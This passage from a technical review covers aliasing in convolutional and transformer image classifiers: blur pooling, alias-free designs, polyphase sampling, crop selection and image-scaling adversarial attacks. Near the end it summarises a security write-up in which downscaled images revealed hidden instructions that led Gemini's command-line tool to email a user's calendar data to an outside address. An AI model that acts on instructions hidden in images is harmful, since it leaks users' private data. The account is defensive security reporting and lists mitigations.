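Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*, varied the blur with depth instead. They found that deeper feature maps had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies, and concluded that deeper layers need stronger blurs. Their filters are 3×3 Gaussians. The network learns each filter's width σ, which must increase from one downsampling layer to the next. In ResNet-101, the starting values of σ range from 0.5 to 2.5.

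A kernel only three pixels wide limits the benefit of a larger σ. At σ = 2.5, its weights in one dimension are about [0.32, 0.35, 0.32], close to a plain average of three pixels. This kernel leaves 30% of the wave that alternates at every pixel (with its sign reversed), whereas [1, 2, 1] removes that wave entirely. But wider Gaussians performed worse in the tests. Hossain and colleagues suggest that wider Gaussians spread features too far across the small maps deep in the network.

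They combined the blur with a new activation function that behaves like a ReLU up to a learned threshold and then levels off at twice that threshold. They describe it as a second low-pass filter, although it limits each value separately rather than averaging neighbouring values. With both changes, ResNet-101's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.5%, and its consistency under diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels rose from 90.0% to 94.1%.

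Separating the two changes gives a less clear picture. With the depth-dependent blur and an ordinary ReLU, accuracy was 80.0% and consistency 91.2%, while Zhang's fixed five-wide blur gave 77.4% and 91.3%. Varying the blur with depth therefore seems to have improved accuracy but not consistency. (The comparison is rough, because the unmodified network scores exactly one point lower in the test that separates the changes than in the main one.)

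Higher accuracy before the attack also explains why the method of Hossain and colleagues does better than the unmodified ResNet-101 against an adversary who picks the worst shift of up to five pixels. Their network lost 16.4 percentage points of accuracy to this attack, while the unmodified one lost 15.9. Zhang's fixed blur had the smallest loss, 14.1 points.

### Why removing information can raise accuracy

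Zhang expected blurring to reduce accuracy and called the improvement surprising. Accuracy improved partly because much of what the blur removes would otherwise have become aliases. In a strided skip connection, the blur even lets more of the input through, because every position contributes to the output instead of one in four.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that aliasing could reduce accuracy in two ways. A network might learn to rely on aliasing artefacts that happen to correlate with certain labels in the training set, and fail when the images change. Or the artefacts might hide real patterns that it could have learned from. To look for signs of this, they removed one sixteenth of the frequency range at a time from the test images. The anti-aliased ResNet-50 beat the ordinary one whichever band was missing. A network trained with stronger data augmentation beat it only when the lowest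 frequencies were missing.

Zhang explains the accuracy gains as regularisation, meaning that blur pooling discourages a network from fitting accidents of its training data. A network that responds similarly to shifted images gets some of the benefit of training on shifted copies. The CIFAR-10 results fit this, since the blur raised the VGG's accuracy only when the training set contained no shifted copies. This benefit cannot fully explain the gains on ImageNet, where the networks trained on random crops, which already shift the image. Zhang also found that the convolution kernels of blur-pooled networks became smoother during training, so blur pooling affects what the other layers learn.

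An experiment by Mouton and colleagues suggests that some of the accuracy gain has nothing to do with aliasing from subsampling. They added the five-wide blur to small three-layer networks on CIFAR-10:

| Total subsampling factor | Accuracy, no blur | Accuracy, blur | Similarity after shift, no blur | Similarity after shift, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no subsampling) | 72.3% | 73.6% | 0.630 | 0.518 |
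| 4 | 73.9% | 74.7% | 0.620 | 0.710 |
| 8 | 72.5% | 73.4% | 0.611 | 0.690 |

The blur made outputs more stable only in the networks that subsampled, as the theory of aliasing predicts. But it raised accuracy in all three, most of all in the network that did not subsample. Blurring therefore seems to have also acted as a general regulariser in these small networks.

The gain also depends on the length of training. When Vasconcelos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 180 epochs instead of 90, the filters added only 0.4 points of accuracy (77.36% to 77.76%), compared with about one point in the shorter runs. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from faster learning. When they combined the longer training with stronger data augmentation, the filters added 1.1 points (77.32% to 78.45%), so longer training does not always shrink the benefit.

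They also checked whether blurring helps only because it makes each output depend on a larger patch of the image. The larger patch does not explain the gain, because a variant designed to enlarge it performed slightly worse than their preferred arrangement in the strided blocks and much worse at the max-pooling layer.

### Shrunken and unusual images

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blur-pooled networks on their own one-pixel shifts and found only a small improvement. When they shrank a photograph and placed it on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction in about 15% of cases, compared with 18% to 20% for the ordinary PyTorch networks. With ordinary crops, the blur-pooled networks were stable on typical photographs, but the rate of changed predictions reached 20% on the least typical ones.

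Hossain and colleagues used the same shrunken-image test, and their figures agree:

| Network | Answer changed, no blur | Answer changed, fixed five-wide blur |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.7% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 19.8% | 13.9% |

Their new activation function, used without blur, cut ResNet-101's rate by about half, from 20.8% to 10.8%, but hardly changed its consistency on full-size images. This suggests that activation functions cause much of the remaining sensitivity to shifts. Azulay and Weiss reached the same conclusion from a different argument, noting that an activation function can create new high frequencies after the blur has removed the old ones.

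Blur pooling also left most of the error in place in a recent test outside classification. In *UNet-AF*, Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026) built a network for sharpening blurred photographs in which every layer avoids aliasing as far as possible, then swapped in other pooling layers one at a time. They measured how closely the output followed the input under circular shifts, including shifts of a fraction of a pixel. Each additional 20 decibels on their scale means a tenfold smaller error. Ordinary max pooling scored 46.3 decibels and Zhang's blurred max pooling 47.0, while a nearly perfect low-pass filter scored 81.6. The network with the nearly perfect filter did not take a maximum, so the gap reflects both that change and the sharper filter.

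### Cost and use in current architectures

Blur pooling adds little running time when it replaces max pooling. In Zhang's CIFAR-10 VGG, computing the maximum at every position added 3.0% to the running time, and the blur added another 5.5% to 9.3% depending on its width. The slowest version took 12.3% longer than the original. By comparison, averaging the network's outputs over every circular shift of a 32×32 image would take 1,024 times as much computation.

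Strided convolutions take more computation to treat, because a convolution at stride 1 computes four times as many outputs as one at stride 2. The page for Zhang's code package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, says that the method usually leaves out the earliest, highest-resolution layers for this reason. A network can reduce the computation by blurring first and then running the convolution at its original stride. Apart from effects at the border, changing the order doesn't change the result, but only if no activation function comes between the two steps, as one does in Zhang's original order. The training library documented in MosaicML's *composer.algorithms.blurpool.blurpool_layers* offers blurring before the convolution as an option. Vasconcelos and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between the two positions in the skip connections (77.14% with a five-wide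 blur before the convolution and 77.15% with a three-wide blur after it).

Adaptive filters are slower. Hossain and colleagues found that training ResNet-101 took 16.3 minutes per epoch without filters, 22.6 with their own method and 24.9 with that of Zou and colleagues. But a sharper fixed filter need not slow a network much. In the photograph-sharpening network of Scanvic and colleagues, replacing max pooling with the near-perfect filter reduced speed only from 293 to 290 images per second. Most of the slowdown in that network came from its redesigned activation and normalisation layers.

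Despite its modest overhead, blur pooling has remained optional. PyTorch Image Models, a widely used library of vision networks, has offered anti-aliased ResNets for years, and its April 2023 release notes on PyPI list several with accuracies between 81.7% and 86.7%. For MobileNetV4, a 2024 design for phones, Hugging Face's *mobilenetv4 pretrained weights* include a version that scores 79.4% on 224-pixel images and is described as "a customization with blur pooling".

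The library's newer entries suggest the same. The release notes from September 2025 to November 2026 in PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models* list the image encoders of Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-V4 among many additions, but do not mention blur pooling or anti-aliasing. Those three encoders are vision transformers, whose patch embedding offers few places to add such a blur. ConvNeXt also starts by cutting the image into patches, each four pixels wide. Its settings in EIR's *Image Models* include patch size, kernel size, normalisation and activation, but no anti-aliasing filter.

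Release notes and lists of settings are indirect evidence, and some models may well use such filters. But recent research papers also treat anti-aliasing as an addition to standard designs. In 2025, Michaeli and Soudry had to modify an existing transformer to make it alias-free, and in 2026, Scanvic and colleagues did the same with the U-Net, a network common in medical imaging and image generation.

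## Why blurring is not enough, and designs with exact guarantees

Convolution can weaken or strengthen the frequencies in its input, but it cannot create new ones. If a network consisted only of convolutions, blurring the input image once would prevent all aliasing. Real networks also apply activation functions after every blur, and these create new frequencies.

### How an activation function undoes the blur

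Azulay and Weiss show the problem with a row that contains a single spike. They place the spike at either of two neighbouring positions, blur the row with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] (without dividing by 16) and keep every second value:

| Spike at | Row | After the blur | After subsampling | After a ReLU with offset −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 3 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 0 4 4 0 (sum 8) | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) |
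| Position 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 1 6 1 0 (sum 8) | 0 1 0 0 (sum 1) |

The blur does its job, since the two subsampled rows have the same sum and so the same global average. But the ReLU removes everything from one row and leaves a response in the other. (Their own table has 6 instead of 1 after the ReLU, as if the function passed values above 5 unchanged. The conclusion is the same either way.)

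Even an ideal low-pass filter does not solve this. After filtering and subsampling, a spike on a retained position becomes a single 1, while a spike between two retained positions becomes two values of 0.64 with smaller positive and negative values on either side. Both outputs sum to 1, but after a ReLU with an offset of −0.8, the first sums to 0.2 and the second to 0.

These examples depend on a well-chosen offset, but Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) show in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that a plain ReLU has the same effect on a smooth wave. A cosine that repeats every 16 pixels has a frequency far below the new Nyquist limit, so no reasonable blur would remove it. Subsampling by two leaves eight samples per cycle. The positive samples in each cycle add up to 2.41 if one of them falls on the crest, and to 2.61 if the crest falls midway between two samples. The difference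 is about 8%, and it shrinks to 0.5% for a wave that repeats every 64 pixels.

Chaman and Dokmanić also explain why another blur after the activation function would come too late. A ReLU treats each value separately, so applying it after subsampling gives the same result as applying it before. When the ReLU comes first, it adds high frequencies to the dense row, and subsampling immediately folds them. Zhang's arrangement blurs after the ReLU, which protects against the high frequencies from that ReLU, but the next ReLU works on the coarse grid and causes the same problem there.

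### Bandwidth and polynomial activation functions

Some functions create far fewer new frequencies than others. Multiplying two waves produces waves at the sum and difference of their frequencies, so squaring a wave of frequency f gives a constant and a wave of frequency 2f:

cos²(2πfx) = ½ + ½cos(4πfx).

Applying a polynomial of degree d to each value of a signal separately multiplies the signal's bandwidth (the highest frequency present) by at most d, because each further multiplication by the signal adds at most the original bandwidth.

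A ReLU has no such limit. It cuts off the negative half of a wave and leaves a corner at each end of the positive half, and a corner takes infinitely many waves to represent. For a cosine of amplitude 1 and frequency f, the ReLU adds waves of amplitude 0.21 at 2f, 0.04 at 4f, 0.02 at 6f, and so on. The GELU, a smoother function common in newer networks, also extends the spectrum without limit.

Using a polynomial is not enough by itself. Chaman and Dokmanić state that if the samples of an alias-free signal are raised to any whole-number power, a shift leaves their sum unchanged, but this fails for cubes. A wave of 1/3 cycle per sample can have the samples 1, −½, −½. Shifted by half a sample, it has the samples ½, ½, −1. The squares sum to 1.5 in both cases, but the cubes sum to 0.75 in the first and −0.75 in the second, because the cube contains a wave of one full cycle per sample, whose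 samples are all equal, like those of a constant.

To make room for the new frequencies, the network interpolates the feature map onto a finer grid, applies the activation function there, removes the high frequencies with a low-pass filter, and returns to the original grid. Karras and colleagues developed this sequence in 2021 for an image generator in which, according to *Alias-Free Convnets*, aliasing had detached fine texture from the structure of the pictures. They kept standard activation functions, so upsampling reduced the aliasing but did not eliminate it.

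If the activation is a polynomial of degree d, upsampling by a factor of (d + 1)/2 before applying it eliminates the aliasing. For a quadratic, the factor is 1.5. On the finer grid, the input's frequencies reach at most 1/3 cycle per sample, and squaring extends them to 2/3. Frequencies above the Nyquist limit of 1/2 fold back, but only down to 1/3. The low-pass filter then removes everything above 1/3, including all the aliases.

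### An alias-free convolutional network

*Alias-Free Convnets* uses this sequence to build a version of ConvNeXt-T in which no layer aliases. Its guarantee covers both whole-pixel and fractional shifts. To shift an image by half a pixel, one finds the curve through its samples that has no frequencies above the Nyquist limit, moves the curve, and samples it again. If every layer treats its input as samples of such a curve, the feature maps move with the image by the corresponding fraction of a sample. Global average pooling then gives the same result for every shift.

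The network replaces each strided convolution in the ordinary ConvNeXt with a convolution at stride 1, followed by an ideal low-pass filter and subsampling. The filter takes the Fourier transform of the feature map, sets the high frequencies to zero and transforms back. The network's convolutions wrap around at the image border, unlike those in the ordinary ConvNeXt. The network also replaces each activation function with a quadratic, which it applies on a grid twice as fine as the feature map's. The quadratic has three trainable coefficients per channel, initially fitted to the GELU.

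Normalisation also had to change. ConvNeXt divides the values at each position by their standard deviation across channels. Because the divisor varies between positions, this is another nonlinear operation that can alias. The alias-free version divides the whole layer by a single standard deviation, which does not change when the image moves.

ConvNeXt's first layer subsamples by four before any activation function is applied, so an ideal filter there would only blur the photograph and discard its fine detail. The alias-free network therefore multiplies the features by a filtered copy of themselves before applying the ideal filter. The product contains difference frequencies, so it can carry some information about fine detail at frequencies low enough to pass through the filter. The copy contains only the lower three quarters of the frequency range, so the product's aliases fall above the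 filter's cutoff and the network does not need to upsample at this resolution.

The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another, with random circular shifts on ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with circular padding | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| + polynomial activation | 81.77% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
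| + ideal filters before subsampling | 78.99% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| + activation in the first layer | 81.51% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| + changed normalisation | 80.66% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| + upsampling around activations | 81.04% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth and fifth versions have ideal filters before every subsampling step, but their predictions still change after about 3% of shifts. Only upsampling around the activation functions eliminates these remaining changes, as expected from Azulay and Weiss's counterexample.

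The finished network is 1.08 points less accurate than the original. *Alias-Free Convnets* attributes most of this loss to the changed normalisation, since the original network rescaled each position separately, which may have acted as an extra nonlinearity. Training on eight GPUs took 418 hours instead of 84, and classifying an image took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39. *Alias-Free Convnets* suggests that specialised code could remove much of this slowdown, as it did for the image generator of Karras and colleagues.

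The proof applies only to circular shifts and to ideal interpolation between pixels. Circular shifts are realistic in a few cases, such as a retinal scan on a plain background or a panoramic camera that turns left or right. Ideal interpolation is more realistic than it may seem, because a lens removes all detail above a certain frequency and camera makers match the sensor to that frequency. However, a camera's internal image processing is nonlinear and can break the equivariance before the photograph reaches the network.

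### An alias-free vision transformer

Attention layers, which combine information across tokens, are an additional obstacle in vision transformers. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It scores each query against every key, then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to give weights for averaging the values. Moving every token by one whole place only reorders this calculation. After a fractional shift, the softmax acts on new scores at new positions, so the output is no longer an exact shifted copy of the original output.

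Michaeli and Soudry avoid this with linear attention, which has no softmax over positions. Write Q, K and V for the tables of queries, keys and values, with one row per token. Each column then acts as a feature map, with one number per position. The output is

Q f(KᵀV),

where f can be any function. Each entry of KᵀV multiplies one column of K by one column of V, position by position, and adds up the products. A shift multiplies the spectra of both columns by the same phase factors, which cancel in this sum. KᵀV is therefore invariant to whole and fractional shifts, and so is f(KᵀV). Each column of the output is a sum of columns of Q with these fixed weights, so it moves with the image.

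The transformer XCiT already has a suitable form of attention, because it compares channels instead of positions and its softmax therefore acts only on numbers that do not change under shifts. Michaeli and Soudry started from XCiT and replaced the parts that alias. Its patch embedding downsamples in several small steps instead of all at once. They added an ideal filter to each step, and the network can still use fine detail before the filters remove it. They also changed the normalisation as in the convolutional network and dropped the position encodings. Removing the encodings from an otherwise ordinary XCiT raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%.

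In the smallest model, the polynomials lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%, and most of the loss came from the patch embedding, which has few layers. Michaeli and Soudry instead used the GELU with upsampling, which leaves a small amount of aliasing. The resulting network is nearly shift-invariant, but there is no proof that its prediction stays the same when the image shifts.

The larger of their two models had an accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary XCiT. Consistency rose from 91.4% to 99.5% for whole-pixel circular shifts and from 89.8% to 99.4% for half-pixel ones. The model also resisted crop shifts better than the ordinary XCiT and three other transformers, but it took 487 hours to train instead of 69.

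The effect on accuracy depended on the amount of training data. When Michaeli and Soudry adapted the larger ImageNet model to three smaller datasets, the alias-free version was 0.2 to 0.4 points more accurate than the ordinary one. When they trained on those datasets from scratch, it was 0.7 to 1.9 points less accurate.

### Adaptive polyphase sampling

Chaman and Dokmanić obtain exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts without removing any aliasing. An ordinary stride-2 layer always keeps the even positions of a row. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses between the even and the odd positions based on the values there.

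The method has three steps. The layer splits the feature map into all its possible subsampled grids, which signal engineers call polyphase components. It then computes the norm of each grid, the square root of its sum of squares. Finally, it keeps the grid with the largest norm. Here it is applied to a row of eight values under circular shifts:

| Shift | Row | Even positions (sum of squares) | Odd positions (sum of squares) | Kept |
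|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 3 1 0 2 4 0 1 | 0 1 2 0 (5) | 3 0 4 1 (26) | 3 0 4 1 |
| One place | 1 0 3 1 0 2 4 0 | 1 3 0 4 (26) | 0 1 2 0 (5) | 1 3 0 4 |
| Two places | 0 1 0 3 1 0 2 4 | 0 0 1 2 (5) | 1 3 0 4 (26) | 1 3 0 4 |

The layer always keeps the values 3, 0, 4 and 1 in the same circular order, and their sum is always 8. Keeping the even positions would have given sums of 3, 8 and 3.

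In two dimensions, a stride of s gives s² grids to choose from. The layer computes each grid's norm over all channels and keeps the same grid in every channel. In a ResNet, the skip path has to use the grid that the main path selected, or their outputs would not line up.

The method is exact because a whole-pixel shift only reorders the grids and moves their contents by whole samples. Neither change affects the norms, so the layer keeps the same values. Activation functions preserve this because they receive the same values before and after the shift, only in different positions. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the global average.

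The values that the layer keeps are still aliased. For the dense row [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1] from Zhang's max-pooling example, the method keeps [1, 1, 1, 1] both before and after a one-pixel shift, so the output is stable but loses the stripes. The guarantee also does not cover half-pixel shifts, which produce sample values that were in none of the original grids.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images, polyphase sampling raised consistency under circular shifts from 90.9% to 100%, while a five-wide blur raised it to 98.2%. The network with polyphase sampling was fully consistent even before training. Polyphase sampling also raised accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%, and to 94.5% when the network blurred before choosing a grid. When the training set included shifted images, however, polyphase sampling gave no clear gain in accuracy.

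The guarantee also holds for unfamiliar images, unlike stability learned from data. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the test images upside down, consistency stayed at 100% with polyphase sampling. It fell from 98.2% to 89.2% with the five-wide blur, and from 97.8% to 84.9% for an ordinary network trained on shifted images.

The guarantee has two exceptions. If two grids have exactly the same norm, the choice between them can depend on their order. This affected at most 10 of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in any network tested. If a feature map has an odd width, a circular shift does not simply swap its grids, because the even and odd positions do not alternate across the edge. With images 30 pixels wide, which produce odd-sized maps inside the network, consistency was 98.1%.

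### Learned and transformer versions

Choosing the grid with the largest norm is convenient but not necessary. Chaman and Dokmanić got about the same accuracy when they kept the grid with the smallest norm. Any score works if it depends only on a grid's contents and does not change when those contents shift by whole samples.

*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2022) therefore learns the score during training. A small convolutional network without pooling processes each grid with the same weights and averages its output into one score. The layer keeps the grid with the highest score. Selecting a single grid gives no useful gradient, so during training the layer mixes the grids in proportions that gradually approach selecting only one. The largest-norm rule is a special case, so a learned score can in principle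 do at least as well.

They also extended the method to segmentation, where a network must label every pixel and therefore return to the original resolution. The upsampling layer puts the retained values back in their original positions and fills the gaps with zeros, and a low-pass filter then smooths the result. The labels move exactly with the image under whole-pixel circular shifts. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, consistency was 100%, 3.3 points above the other methods they tested.

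The same idea works for the patch grid of a transformer. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) considers every offset of the grid and uses the one that maximises a shift-invariant score. For transformers that restrict attention to square windows, it chooses the position of the windows in the same way. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* instead moves the input so that the grid with the largest norm lines up with the top-left corners of the windows, which leaves the attention operation unchanged.

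### Choosing a crop before the network runs

The methods so far change the network, and most require retraining it. Shifman and Weiss leave the network unchanged and choose which part of the image it receives. Their method scores every crop of a fixed size, discards any crop that scores lower than one of its eight neighbours or lies at the edge of the range of crop positions, and passes the highest-scoring remaining crop to the network. If the image shifts by a pixel, the same crop usually still has the highest score, so the network receives exactly the same pixels.

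The score must depend only on the pixels in the crop, but it need not locate the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, sums the products and takes the remainder after dividing by a constant. Another uses a filter that responds to bright or dark blobs of a certain size.

This gives a guarantee for crop shifts, although only a probabilistic one. Suppose the image is n pixels wide and the crop k pixels wide, and write m = n − k + 1 for the number of crop positions in each direction. An adversary who can move the frame by up to Δ pixels brings (m + 2Δ)² crop positions into play, and (m − 2Δ)² of them lie inside the frame wherever it moves. If the highest-scoring crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that the adversary cannot change it is at least

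((m − 2Δ)/(m + 2Δ))².

With crops of 140 pixels from a 224-pixel image, m is 85, and the bound is 91% for one-pixel shifts and 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels. Smaller crops improve the bound but show the network less of the image, and a 140-pixel crop already contains only 39% of it.

Actual stability is higher, because a network often gives the same result for two different crops. With the blob filter and one-pixel crop shifts, the share of images for which no shift changed DINOv2's predicted class rose from 93.5% to 98.8%. The share for which no shift changed the nearest neighbour rose from 62.4% to 95.1%, compared with 89.8% for the alias-free ConvNeXt. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, and ConvNeXt-T's fell from 78.3% to 72.9%, so the loss of accuracy depends on how well a network classifies partial views.

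To handle circular shifts, the method can include crops that wrap around the edge of the image. A circular shift then leaves the set of candidate crops unchanged, so the network always receives the same crop. With this version, DINOv2 was 100% consistent under whole-pixel circular shifts and had an accuracy of 83.9%.

### What each method guarantees

The difference between whole-pixel and fractional guarantees is large in practice. In the table below, an adversary picks the worst circular shift for each image, up to about 31 pixels for ConvNeXt-T and six for XCiT. The last column covers fractional shifts of at most one pixel in each direction.

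| Network | Accuracy, unshifted | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift | Worst shift within one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, ordinary | 82.1% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, polyphase | 82.1% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T, alias-free | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| XCiT-Small, ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% | not tested |
| XCiT-Small, polyphase | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% | not tested |
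| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% | not tested |

Polyphase sampling does fairly well on half-pixel shifts because they all differ by whole pixels, so the network responds to them in only a few distinct ways. It did worse than the ordinary network on shifts by a wider range of fractions. This may be because the norms change as the image moves by a fraction of a pixel, and the layer can switch abruptly from one grid to another. This weakness matters because camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels.

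The guarantees and their costs compare as follows:

| Method | Whole-pixel circular shifts | Fractional circular shifts | Crop shifts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur pooling | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee | Little extra time |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | Exact | Exact | No guarantee | 1.1 points of accuracy, 5 times the training time |
| Alias-free XCiT | Nearly exact in tests | Nearly exact in tests | No guarantee | 0.2 points of accuracy, 7 times the training time |
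| Polyphase sampling | Exact, apart from ties and odd sizes | No guarantee | No guarantee | 46% more running time in a ResNet-18 |
| Crop selection | Exact with wrap-around crops | No guarantee | Probabilistic, weaker for larger shifts | 1.4 to 5.4 points of accuracy with ordinary crops |

No method can guarantee a correct answer under every crop shift, since the object may leave the frame, but the designs with exact guarantees for circular shifts still help. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, the alias-free network's worst-case accuracy under crop shifts was up to two percentage points higher than the polyphase version's. Polyphase sampling raised the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's consistency under crop shifts from 90.8% to 95.1%, but a five-wide blur alone did just as well. Combining the two gave 96.3%.

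For someone who already has a large trained model, crop selection takes the least computation, because it needs no training and only one run of the network per image. Polyphase sampling suits a new network that will mostly face whole-pixel shifts. Of these methods, only the alias-free designs also handle fractional shifts reliably, but the computation needed to train them is probably the main obstacle to using them at scale.

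## How an adversarial perturbation can exploit aliasing

A one-pixel shift changes the aliases in a feature map incidentally, but an attacker who controls the pixels can choose the aliases by adding a fine pattern that subsampling turns into a coarse one.

### Alternating pixels

Take a row of grey pixels with the value 100. Add 2 to every even pixel and subtract 2 from every odd one:

| | Pixels | Stride 2 | [1, 2, 1] blur, then stride 2 |
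|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 100 100 100 100 100 | 100 100 100 | 100 100 100 |
| Perturbed | 102 98 102 98 102 98 | 102 102 102 | 100 100 100 |

For example, a perturbation could change a row of pixels with value 100 so that they alternate between 98 and 102. The average of any two neighbours is still 100, but a stride of 2 that keeps only the raised pixels increases the whole output by 2. Blurring first with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 prevents this, because (98 + 2 × 102 + 98)/4 = 100. The pattern has a frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel, which aliases to zero when sampled with a stride of 2.

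The attacker can produce other coarse patterns in the same way. Multiplying a slowly varying pattern by +1 and −1 at alternate pixels gives a fine ripple whose local average is close to zero, and subsampling recovers the slow pattern.

The perturbation has an amplitude of 2 both before and after subsampling, so folding does not make it larger. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 2 could get the same output without aliasing by adding 2 to every pixel. With aliasing, the perturbation starts as fine texture and ends up at a frequency that later layers use to recognise objects. The network's weights still have to amplify it to change the predicted class.

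Some of that amplification can happen before the subsampling. The kernel [−1, 2, −1], which detects fine detail, turns the alternating pattern of ±2 into one of ±8. A stride of 2 then produces a uniform change of 8. A uniform perturbation of the input could not have produced this change, because the kernel maps it to zero. A blur between the convolution and the subsampling removes the alternating pattern.

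Aliasing also reduces the L2 size of the perturbation that some attacks need. A uniform change of e across an image of N pixels has an L2 size of e√N. If a layer keeps one pixel in four, the attacker can get the same output by changing only those pixels, which halves the L2 size. With a [1, 2, 1] blur before the subsampling, the smallest perturbation that raises every output by e is the uniform one, with an L2 size of e√N. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker needs a change of e with or without the blur. On this reasoning, anti-aliasing should help more against L2 attacks than against L-infinity attacks.

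In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) give a two-dimensional toy example of this kind. A strided convolution computes the horizontal gradient of an image, and adding a fine pattern of strength 16/255 to the image completely changes the output. They describe the altered image as indistinguishable from the original, although a pattern that strong should be visible on a plain background at normal viewing distance.

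### Images that change when they shrink

In the clearest case, an attacker exploits aliasing before the network runs. Most classifiers need images of a fixed size, so software first shrinks larger photographs. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen et al., 2019) showed that an attacker can prepare a large image that looks like one thing at full size and another after shrinking.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to how resizing software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of a few old ones. In the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow they examined, the averaging window for bilinear resizing was always two pixels wide, however much the image shrank. When an image shrinks fivefold in each direction, these windows cover at most (2/5)², or 16%, of its pixels. The rest have no effect on the result, so an attacker can leave them unchanged.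 Quiring and colleagues call this targeted aliasing.

The attack was tested with 36 people and a VGG19 classifier. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the manipulated images once the shrinking factor exceeded five. With the Pillow library, which widens its bilinear and bicubic windows as the image shrinks, the participants always noticed the hidden picture.

Unlike ordinary adversarial perturbations, these attacks require no knowledge of the classifier, and they can make the shrunken image a normal picture of the wrong class. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that they would therefore work even on a network that resisted every adversarial perturbation.

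As with other aliasing, the remedy is to filter before subsampling. Area scaling averages all the pixels that each new pixel covers, so no small subset controls the result. Faint traces of the manipulation can remain and sometimes cause a wrong label, though not the one the attacker wanted. Quiring and colleagues also proposed repairing the image before scaling it, by replacing each pixel that the software will read with the median of its neighbours. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concluded that the attacks are easy to detect and defeat, but most of the defences tested in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* failed when the attacker targeted the resizing step and the classifier together.

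The same weakness later appeared in multimodal systems. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show text instructions once the system has shrunk them. In Google's Gemini command-line tool, such an image caused the model to email a user's calendar data to an outside address. The tool was set to approve such actions without asking the user. The method also worked on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, a non-Google product.

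Trail of Bits advise against relying on the choice of resizing algorithm for protection. They recommend limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the exact image the model receives, and asking for confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) still found the weakness in four closed models, although the hidden instructions changed a web agent's behaviour in only about 4% of cases.

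The success of these attacks isn't evidence about aliasing inside a network, because the conditions are different. A resizer may use only a few of the image's pixels, and the attacker can change those by a large amount. A stride-2 convolution with a 3×3 kernel uses every pixel, and the usual adversarial limit allows each pixel value to change by only about 3% of its range.

### Aliasing in adversarially trained networks

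If adversarial perturbations exploit aliasing inside networks, networks that resist them might alias less. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) tested this in *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs* by measuring how much aliasing each strided convolution produces.

They run the convolution twice, once normally and once at stride 1. They take the Fourier transform of the stride-1 output and keep only the frequencies that the coarse grid can carry, which gives the spectrum that alias-free subsampling would have produced. Their measure is the total absolute difference between this clean spectrum and the actual one, averaged over K feature maps:

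AM = (1/K) Σₖ ‖F_clean,k − F_actual,k‖.

The difference consists of the alias terms in the folding formula, so the measure is zero when nothing aliases. However, the measure does not adjust for the strength of the feature maps, so a network whose feature maps have smaller values gets a lower score even if the same proportion of its signal is aliased.

The study compared adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, with networks that had ordinary training. All were WideResNet-28-10 or PreAct ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. In the WideResNets, the correlation between aliasing and robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from −0.77 to −0.97 across the four downsampling operations. In the ResNet-18s, the robust networks aliased less in the earlier downsampling layers, but there was no significant difference in the deepest one.

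These correlations mostly reflect the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The ordinary networks all had a robust accuracy of zero and the adversarially trained ones did not, so anything else that adversarial training changes would correlate with robustness too. The two ordinary WideResNets differed noticeably in how much they aliased, yet neither had any robustness.

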